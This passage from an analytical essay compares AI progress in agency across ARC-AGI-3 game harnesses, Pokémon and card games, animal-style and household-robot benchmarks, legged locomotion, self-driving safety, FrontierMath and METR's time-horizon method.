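| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
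| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure includes a correction to the human baseline. The foundation first compared systems with the second-best person on each level, but switched to the median because one lucky early choice could decide the second-best result. Even after the correction, a score of 0.50 per cent is about what a system would get for matching people on the first level of one game in ten and achieving nothing else.

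Memory probably explains most of the difference between Astra's two scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so badly. It reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. That is room for at most 42 grids of 4,096 cells each, while a later level in one of the games takes a person about 50 moves.

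OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the system summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding fault with the harness, but ARC Prize has since tested Astra on the semi-private games with both features, in the condition it calls the Provider Adapter.

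ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at six settings for how much it reasons before acting. The setting made little difference with the Provider Adapter, where all six scores were between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, this is the clearest sign of the harness's importance, because Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

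An odd pattern in the Standard results also points to memory. Astra scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off, but only 17.5 per cent on the low setting. Without private reasoning, a model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. A little private reasoning could then lower the score, because the harness discards it.

If memory is the explanation, Astra could already infer the rules and goals of most of these games, and the Standard harness made it lose much of what it had inferred. ARC Prize defends that harness, arguing that every company's model faces the same conditions and that a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Choosing what to record is part of carrying out a long task, but the human testers did not lose their train of thought after every move. The adapter results are therefore better for comparing Astra with people,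 and the Standard results for comparing it with other models. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average.

The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. Human testers cost much less, at about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each one they completed.

### When a harness supplies the strategy

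Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. The Provider Adapter harness preserves and condenses the model's own work, and ARC Prize's description of it mentions no hints about the games. Other harnesses include such hints, so scores obtained with them need to be interpreted differently.

Researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three of the public games. The foundation then tried it on others. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. These results show that the model could read the grids and choose sensible moves when it had a suitable strategy, but that the strategy did not work everywhere and the model didn't come up with a better one.

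Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, had a stronger model write notes on the games for a smaller one, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The smaller model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 per cent, and it used a third as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). This is an efficient way to pass knowledge between models, but the smaller model was following a walkthrough. Strands Agents, another software maker, reports 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16. *Schema* (2026) explains that the foundation does not release the non-public games for general academic use, so Strands Agents presumably used the public ones.

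A harness can also make a model reconsider its beliefs. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system in which every entry in the model's memory has a confidence rating, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule that several observations have confirmed. The harness starts a round of revision after each lost game or completed level, and at regular intervals. A model that revises its beliefs only when prompted lacks part of agency, although the model and harness together may have that part.

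### What Astra did in the games

Astra used its memory to keep notes in a compact notation that it invented for each game. The notes recorded where objects were, which clicks controlled them and what Astra planned to do next. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", means that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate test with a harness that could run code, Astra wrote its own programs for the maze game. One found routes, another predicted the patrols, and a third compared those predictions with what happened.

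Astra described an unfamiliar situation in symbols, reasoned about the symbols and checked the result. This is close to what Kirsh thought an agent needed and very unlike Brooks's Creatures, which were supposed to manage without a full model of the world. Astra's success is evidence against the agency premise, at least for worlds like these, because it seems to have achieved its goals largely through language and abstract reasoning, the supposedly recent abilities.

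In summer 2025, the foundation held a contest on a preview of the test. The winner, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. It searched widely for a winning combination and scored 12.58 per cent on hidden games. The games have changed since, so this score isn't comparable with later ones, but the systems that later mastered the test had first learned from text. That fits Karpathy's view that an agent needs a good starting point before trial and error can help it.

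Brooks could fairly object that the test leaves out much of what makes the real world difficult. A grid with 16 colours has no shadows or blur, so the designers have already done some of the perceptual work, although the player must still work out which cells form an object. Nothing moves while the player thinks, so the games don't test whether it can respond in good time, as Brooks requires. ARC Prize accepts that the games are closed and deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result), and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

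Practice on similar games may also explain some of the progress. The foundation thinks this happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or design. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on those, the model correctly assumed, without being told, that the number 3 stood for green. Developers could likewise generate thousands of games that resemble ARC-AGI-3 and train models on them. The private games have different mechanics from the public ones, so a model couldn't simply memorise solutions. But it could learn good ways to explore a coloured grid, which might be of little use in an unfamiliar office.

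### Pokémon and other commercial games

Commercial games are longer and richer, but many have walkthroughs online. In early 2025, Claude got stuck in a cave in *Pokémon Red* because it could not use what it knew, even though it had screenshots, a place to keep notes, and tools for pressing buttons and moving around the screen.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the companion game, *Pokémon Blue*, in May 2025 with much more help. An independent developer had built a harness that extracted information from the game's memory, kept a map, and let the model call on separate copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. According to Google's technical report on the model, the first completed run took about 813 hours, and a second took 406 after the developer had improved the harness. Gemini's knowledge of the series sometimes hurt its play. In a later remake, the player must give tea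 to thirsty guards, so Gemini spent a long time looking for tea, which does not exist in the original.

By mid-2026, models needed less help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished that remake, *Pokémon FireRed*, with a harness that supplied only images. Strands Agents says Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also finished it from screenshots. This is progress on the weakness that Erdil described, since the models can now act on their knowledge over a very long game. But *FireRed* dates from 2004, and guides to it are widely available. Sol's score of 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a model could finish *FireRed* and still do badly in an unfamiliar game, though the official harness accounts for some of that low score.

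*Slay the Spire 2* is a better test of what a model can do without a walkthrough. It came out after the cut-off date for Sol's training data, and its daily challenges are randomised, so no guide could list the right moves. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, showed Sol beating one of them. This is a single success, with no figure for how often Sol fails. The game is also the sequel to a well-documented card game, so Sol was roughly in the position of an experienced player trying a new edition. Erdil asked for evidence of competent play in a Pokémon game without a known walkthrough, which would require more invention over a longer time.

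### Knowing when not to act

All these games reward a player for continuing, but in another of Colin Fraser's file-search puzzles, which Erdil and Barnett discussed, the best choice is to do nothing. A directory contains ten files, and one of them, chosen at random, holds a password worth $3. Opening a file costs $1. A player who keeps going opens an average of 5.5 files to find the password, and so loses $2.50 on average. According to Erdil, the models usually started opening files anyway.

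The puzzle also tests whether a player can abandon a bad plan. With *n* files left, the average gain from searching them all is

3 − (*n* + 1)/2 dollars.

This is positive only if fewer than five files remain, regardless of the money already spent. A model that has spent its first dollar on an empty file should therefore stop. If it continues, it should still stop after the second, third, fourth or fifth empty file, but after the sixth it should finish the search.

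We can't infer from Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score how it would do here, because in those games it is always told to win. A fair retest of newer models would have to vary the numbers, since people have discussed the puzzle publicly. With a prize of $6, for instance, searching all ten files gains 50 cents on average, so a model that has only learned to refuse would get it wrong.

### Tests modelled on animals

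Tests designed for animals are a sensible way to find out whether machines have animal competence. The Animal-AI environment is a simulated arena where an agent with a simple round body looks for food. Some tasks put the food behind a barrier, so the agent must first move away from the food to reach it. In others, the food rolls out of sight, and the agent has to remember that it still exists. Researchers in Cambridge and London held a competition in this environment in 2019 and kept the test tasks hidden from the entrants.

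Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave some of the same tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their results with those of 30 of the AI systems. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, and both did badly at using tools. The children were much better at making detours, finding food by ruling out places where it couldn't be, and keeping track of hidden objects. So the systems could move towards visible food but often failed when they had to act on something they could not see. Many animals can track hidden objects, which gives the evolutionary argument some support. But the systems were small by today's standards and had learned mostly by trial and error in the arena.

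In 2024, Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues put general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in control of the same body. The models completed some tasks without special training, but the children still did better. Those models are more than two years older than Astra, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

In 2023, Zador and a large group of colleagues proposed a more demanding standard, the embodied Turing test. An artificial animal passes if it interacts with the world as skilfully as its living counterpart, whereas Turing's original test requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The group chose such tasks because they draw on abilities that evolved long ago and that people share with other animals. They suggested starting with simple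 species and working upwards. Their paper proposed a research programme and reported no results.

Engineers have made progress on part of this programme with a virtual rodent, which Diego Aldarondo and colleagues at Harvard and Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. They filmed freely moving rats, reconstructed their posture in three dimensions, and built a realistic rat body in a physics simulator. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to move that body the way the real rats had moved. The network could also copy movements it had not seen in training. Its internal activity predicted the activity of neurons in two movement-related areas of the real rats' brains better than measurements of the rats' movements did.

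This result counts against the transfer premise for movement, because the researchers copied a finished example and did not need to repeat the search that produced it. It is much less informative about agency, because the real rats had already decided where to go and when to stop, and the network only had to reproduce the motion. The network also did this in a simulator, where joints do not wear out and a failed attempt uses only computing time.

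## What robots can and cannot do

Moravec and Brooks originally made their claims about machines with bodies, and some kinds of these machines have since progressed much faster than others. Four-legged robots can hike in the mountains, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. But in a 2026 contest for household robots, held in simulation, the winner finished just under half of its chores.

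### Walking

Many legged robots now learn to walk in a simulator and then use the same neural network on real ground. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor. The network received measurements such as joint angles and body tilt, and chose where each joint should move next. Training rewarded it for keeping to a requested speed and penalized it for falling or wasting effort. Learning to cross flat ground took under four minutes, and learning to cross rough ground took about twenty.

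No simulator matches the real world exactly. Motors weaken as they heat up, for example, and floors get dusty. Engineers deal with this by varying the simulated conditions during training, a method known as domain randomisation. One simulated robot gets a slippery floor and a heavy load, while another gets weak motors and a delay before each command takes effect. Random shoves knock them off balance. A gait that depends on a precise amount of friction fails on most of these robots, so training favours gaits that work on nearly all of them. Such a gait should also work on the real robot if its conditions fall within the range simulated.

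In *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (2020), Joonho Lee and colleagues gave the neural network controlling a four-legged robot a record of the robot's recent movements. If a foot has just slid, the network can adjust the gait for slippery ground. The robot had no cameras and the network had trained only on rigid, simulated ground, yet the robot walked through mud, snow, rubble and running water. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Takahiro Miki and colleagues added sensors that map the terrain ahead. Their robot finished an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for human hikers.

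Walking suits this method because the feet touch the ground at only a few points, almost any footing that keeps the body upright will do, and the robot can correct a bad step with the next one. A backflip also suits it because the result depends mainly on the robot's own body, which its makers can measure. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned against being dazzled by such feats, which they contrasted with climbing stairs or picking up a glass of water.

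Animals have been moving around for more than half a billion years, so if the evolutionary argument is right, engineers should have struggled with walking for a long time. They did, but the method that eventually worked needed only twenty minutes of training. This counts against the transfer premise, at least for useful walking. Matching animals in every respect is harder. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks pointed out that people store energy in their tendons and reuse it at the next step, whereas two-legged robots stay upright by pumping energy into their legs with powerful motors. When such a robot falls, its legs can swing hard enough to injure someone. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, so the safety of small models is weak evidence that full-sized ones are safe. Brooks advises staying at least three metres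 away from a full-sized robot while it walks.

### Why hands are harder

A robot hand has to move objects, which a walking robot mostly tries to avoid. Contact forces also change abruptly. A finger a millimetre away from a cup exerts no force on it, but a moment later it may be pushing the cup over. A simulator that puts the cup a millimetre out of place can therefore get the result completely wrong.

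Friction causes similar trouble. Suppose two fingers hold a paper cup that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams) by pressing on its sides. Friction can support at most the pressing force multiplied by a coefficient, μ, which depends on the surfaces. With two fingers each pressing with force *F*, the cup stays up only if

2 × μ × *F* ≥ 3 newtons.

If the cup is dry and the coefficient of friction μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3 newtons. If the cup is wet and μ is 0.25, each must press with at least 6 newtons, which may crush it. Domain randomisation can't produce one grip that works for every cup. The right grip depends on the cup, so the robot has to detect when it begins to slip.

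Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a wooden block, but a crumpled towel can take so many shapes that describing it would require thousands. The simulator also has to compute how each part of the towel pulls on the parts next to it.

Robots can still learn some physical skills with enough simulated training. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a human-like hand on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand then solved the cube in about 60 per cent of attempts after a moderate scramble, and 20 per cent after the hardest ones. The failures were mostly in handling the cube, since an ordinary program had worked out the solution for the hand to follow.

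### How a vision-language-action model works

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by recording people as they operate robots. The usual way to learn from the recordings is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many research teams start from π0.5, a model that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe how such a model works and how they adapted it:

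1. The developers take a network that has already learned from images and text. It can connect the word "fridge" with a picture of one, but it has never opened a fridge.
2. People operate a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the operator's commands. The developers train the network to give the same commands in the same situations.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, produces a short sequence of commands, 30 at a time in this case. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them in several rounds until they form a plausible movement. This avoids a problem with simply averaging the demonstrations. If half the operators reached to the left of a vase and half to the right, the average movement would hit the vase.
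4. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, looks again and produces the next one.

A model trained only to copy successful demonstrations can struggle to recover from a small mistake, because no demonstration showed it how. Some developers therefore add reinforcement learning, so that the model also learns from its own mistakes. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reports that a model trained this way won the RoboEval contest with a success rate of 99.3 per cent. The tasks were fairly short and took place in simulation, and the organisers tested the model on 1,000 unpublished starting arrangements for each one. The second and third teams did almost as well.

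Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics uses the same general approach. In the company's own tests in 2025, the model succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on seven of eight short tasks after at most 100 demonstrations.

### A hundred household chores

Longer chores are a much harder test. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), a simulated robot with wheels, two arms and pincers for hands had to complete 100 tasks in detailed models of homes, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The organisers supplied 200 demonstrations of each task, averaging about six minutes each. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by the team whose system came second, reports the official results on arrangements that the organisers had kept hidden. Each system attempted every task 20 times, with a time limit one and a half times the average for a person operating the same robot.

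The winner completed 48.2 per cent of the attempts, and the runner-up 41.2 per cent. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the best result in 2025 was 12.4 per cent, on 50 tasks and with a more generous time limit. In its developers' own tests, the system built by He and colleagues completed 38.1 per cent of attempts at those original 50 tasks, so the newer tasks don't explain the improvement.

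People steering the robot recorded 200 successful examples of every task, so its body isn't the main obstacle. Results from He and colleagues suggest that unreliability is a large part of the problem. When they took the best result for each starting arrangement from all their past evaluations, the success rate was 79.5 per cent, about twice that of a single run. Some version of their system had therefore managed most of these arrangements at least once. The organisers prohibit entries assembled this way, because nobody can know in advance which attempt will succeed.

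Kirsh's objection that the surroundings don't always show what to do next also applies to long chores. As He and colleagues note, a robot can see nearly the same view at different stages of a task, so it may not be able to tell from a single image whether to open a cupboard or close it. Their system receives images from the previous two seconds and an estimate of how far the task has progressed.

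Robots also recover poorly from mistakes. The Robot Learning Collective, which won in 2025, noted that its training data contained only successful demonstrations. Larchenko and colleagues, who entered for the same team in 2026, found that many attempts ended after a single failed grasp. They wrote examples of recovery for a specialised model that turned on a radio, and its success rate rose from about 50 per cent to between 60 and 75. Some apparent clumsiness in household robots is therefore a failure of agency, because the robot doesn't detect that its plan has gone wrong or has no alternative to try.

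Even a perfect score wouldn't establish general competence, because contestants knew all 100 tasks in advance and only the arrangements were new. Larchenko and colleagues replaced the text instructions with a learned code for each task, so their model couldn't start a task outside the list. The contest also used the same simulator for training and testing, so the scores don't include any loss of skill on a real robot.

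### When a language model controls the robot

General-purpose language models now offer a way to separate planning from physical skill. *RoboDojo* is a simulated test in which a two-armed robot sorts, packs, builds and handles soft objects. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, which had no training as a robot controller, with 40 published robot models. Astra looked at camera images and chose where the robot's hands should go, one target at a time. It came first with an average success rate of 22.48 per cent, whereas GPT-5.5, an earlier model from OpenAI, managed 0.88. DM0.5, the best of the robot models, had very different strengths:

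| Kind of task in RoboDojo | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation to new conditions | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% |

Astra was much better than models trained on robots at adapting to new conditions and instructions, but much worse at precise movement. This supports Moravec's view that fine physical skill is hard, but it is difficult to square with the premise that adaptive agency is harder for AI than language, because Astra learned largely from text. Its poor score on long tasks is harder to interpret, because Astra may have planned badly, or planned well and dropped an object partway through.

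Larchenko and colleagues gave Astra more help in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Before the test, it practised each task, was allowed to reset the scene and try again, and wrote instructions for itself. During the test, it chose targets such as a position for the pincers, and an ordinary control program adjusted the joints 30 times a second to reach them. On 14 tasks, Astra satisfied 64 per cent of the goal conditions on average, compared with 11 per cent for the team's vision-language-action model. The comparison favours Astra because the team picked tasks where its own model was weak and Astra had usually done better in trials.

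Astra also had advantages it wouldn't have in a real kitchen. The simulated depth camera measured positions to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, and the simulation stopped while Astra was thinking. An attempt typically took about 17 times as long as the events it simulated. Brooks required a Creature to respond in good time, and a robot that needs several minutes to react is too slow to stop a pan of milk from boiling over.

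One solution is to have the language model plan while a faster network moves the arms. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes one such combination, in which the faster network, π0.5, supplied 85.6 per cent of the control steps and Astra generated or corrected the rest. But good planning can't make up for a hand that isn't precise enough. When Larchenko and colleagues let Astra step in only after their model had got stuck, the pair earned no credit in eight attempts at attaching a camera to a tripod and making cabinet doors.

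### Real objects and the sense of touch

Figure and Tesla plan to train humanoid robots largely on video of people using their hands. Brooks argued in 2025 that this would not produce human-like dexterity, because the video leaves out touch. Learning from large amounts of data has worked for speech, images and text, but he says engineers in each case could build on existing ways of capturing the information people need. For speech, telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound a listener must hear to understand what is said. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

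The human hand also has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots will need better touch sensing than anyone has yet built.

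The experiment doesn't quite show this, since she did light the match. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, but the result suggests that fingertip touch matters more for doing the task quickly and reliably than for being able to do it. One of Brooks's readers made a similar point, citing a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks replied that she moves very differently from other people, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag, recognise several objects and pull out the right one.

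Brooks had cited a set of 15 challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, which included turning a sock inside out, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Holson expected the challenges to take years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. Holson had thought spreading peanut butter would need force feedback and handling a key would need a hand with many fingers. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him admitting that he was wrong, because the robots had used only cameras and pincers.

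Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52 per cent, but not the number of trials. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. A similar network without earlier training on robots never succeeded, so general physical experience seems to carry over between tasks. The company attributes Moravec's paradox mainly to a shortage of data from such experience, an explanation that also bears on why language came first.

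These results refute the strongest version of Brooks's argument, that a robot without touch can't learn such tasks. But he was writing about robots that could replace people in any manual job, and a robot that fails nearly half the time couldn't. Adding touch might make it reliable, but so might more practice.

Other tests on real robots suggest that practice at recovery helps. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports 20 trials on each of 12 tabletop tasks. Their model succeeded in 58 per cent of the trials, against 27 per cent for π0.5. They also had a robot make pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes. When the robot failed at one step with the filter, simply trying again worked in 14 of 100 trials. An added network that took account of what the robot had just done raised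 this to 94.

The developers ran those tests themselves, so the results call for some caution. The same researchers report 45.4 per cent for their system on the public arrangements in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, but the entry under its name scored 32.0 per cent on the hidden ones. Physical Intelligence also announced more capable models in 2026. It says one has enough memory for tasks longer than ten minutes, and OODA Loop's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain* reports that another, π0.7, can direct robots through tasks they never trained on. These are company claims, and the most useful check would be for outsiders to test the robots in homes the developers have never seen.

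Forecasts for humanoid robots still differ widely. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the problem was only a few years from being solved, according to Scientific American. Six months later, Brooks said the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

### From a first drive to a taxi service

Driving shows how long it can take to turn a working demonstration into a dependable service. In 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2 per cent of the 2,849-mile trip, while they worked the accelerator and brake. Twenty-five years later, in 2020, Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix.

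In some ways driving is easier than washing up. A car has only a few controls, and the driver tries not to touch anything. The hard part is that mistakes are so costly that even very rare ones matter. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, their chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be about

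(1 − 0.0000000109)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that they were safer than human drivers. Cars that were only as safe as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. A self-driving minivan in 1995 needed a human to steer for about 51 miles of a single trip.

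Waymo has since gathered much stronger evidence. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless service with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury. They work for Waymo, though the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The distance was enough to show a reduction in injuries, but too short to show whether the service also reduces deaths.

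Brooks also points out that the meaning of "self-driving" has changed. It used to mean a car that could go wherever its passenger asked with no further human help. When he wrote in 2025, the cars had nobody in the driver's seat, but people monitored them remotely and occasionally sent instructions. Tesla's robotaxis also carried a safety operator in the passenger seat. Companies can therefore offer a useful service before their cars can handle every unusual situation alone, as long as the cars can wait safely for help.

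Household robots could use remote helpers too, and a dropped sock is much less serious than a crash. But owners will want the robots to work without constant attention. A robot that attempts 20 chores a day, or 140 a week, would have to succeed 99.3 per cent of the time to fail only once a week. The winner of RoboEval reached that level on short simulated tasks, while the winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge would leave about 73 of the 140 chores unfinished.

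## How the same models improved at mathematics and at long computer tasks

A household robot can fail because of its hands, its cameras or its planning, and its score alone doesn't show which. Mathematics and computer work allow a cleaner comparison because the same language models do both, on the same chips and without a body. If models improve faster at one than the other, the cause must be the tasks or how developers train for them.

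In their 2025 conversation, Erdil and Barnett already thought models had improved much more at programming and mathematics than at agency. Erdil recalled that in about five years, models had gone from being worse than almost any human programmer to ranking among the best in the world in programming competitions. He thought their progress in mathematics was just as dramatic, and it was faster than he had predicted. He saw some progress in agency, but no clear trend that he could extrapolate. Researchers have since measured progress in mathematics and agency in much more detail.

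### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. Models may search the web and run code, but they can't simply look up the answers, because Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private.

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the tier's 50 problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13 per cent, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The progress isn't confined to one company, since an OpenAI comparison reproduced by the software company Vellum gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8 per cent.

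The first and last of these scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath that fixed errors in 42 per cent of all its problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Tier 4 now has 43 problems, and the main scores count only the 41 private ones. A score of 97.6 per cent is therefore 40 out of 41. The errors may have made early models look worse than they were, but they can't explain much of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent would mean that the best model solved only about 9 per cent of the others.

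OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, also has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch was using before the correction, along with their solutions. A model that had memorised these should do better on them than on the 20 that Epoch holds back. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, solving 25 per cent of the 28 and 55 per cent of the 20, though Epoch says the difference isn't statistically significant. This suggests that GPT-5.4 Pro hadn't memorised the problems, but it is only indirect evidence about Astra.

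Models have also solved a few problems whose answers nobody knew. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve one from Epoch's separate collection of open problems, a question about hypergraphs (networks where one link can join more than two points). AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution and planned to publish it. A specialist's confirmation is weaker evidence than peer review but much stronger than a company's own claim. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved the problem too.

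Hard mathematics requires some persistence, because a model has to try an approach, see that it fails and choose another. But the problem stays the same while the model works, and the problem statement specifies exactly what would count as an answer. Long computer tasks often lack one or both of these advantages.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures agency in software by the length of task a model can complete. To set a task's length, METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do it and averages the times of those who succeed. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon is not how long a model can run unattended, since models usually finish several times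 faster than people.

Each long task has to be a connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Understanding AI describes an eight-hour task that involves speeding up a tool for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips without breaking any of the tool's functions.

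METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, its odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. The formula in METR (2026) amounts to

odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

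Suppose a model completes half of all four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of one-hour tasks. Then *h* is four hours. An 80 per cent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so (4 ÷ 1)<sup>*β*</sup> must equal 4, and *β* is 1. The curve then predicts odds of 1 to 4 on a 16-hour task, or a 20 per cent chance of success, and odds of 16 to 1 on a 15-minute task, or 94 per cent. Real results never fit the curve this neatly, so METR uses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

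The invented model's 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon, and the gap is usually wider for real models. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), 80 per cent horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50 per cent horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80 per cent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, a tenfold difference that implies a *β* of about 0.6. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore more useful to anyone who needs a task done dependably.

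METR's method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In software they generally are, which limits how far Moravec's paradox applies there. If the hardest tasks for people were the easiest for computers, AI would succeed more often on longer tasks. But the relationship between length and difficulty is loose. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so something besides length made some of them hard.

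### From minutes to hours

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. That change alone raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. In March METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

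Even with these revisions, the horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, equivalent to doubling every four or five months. Erdil had no clear trend in agency to extrapolate in early 2025, but METR now has one for software tasks that a computer can score automatically.

The individual values are much less certain. METR warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable, because it has only about 230 tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. Near the top of the range, a handful of tasks can change a model's horizon considerably. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done extremely well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

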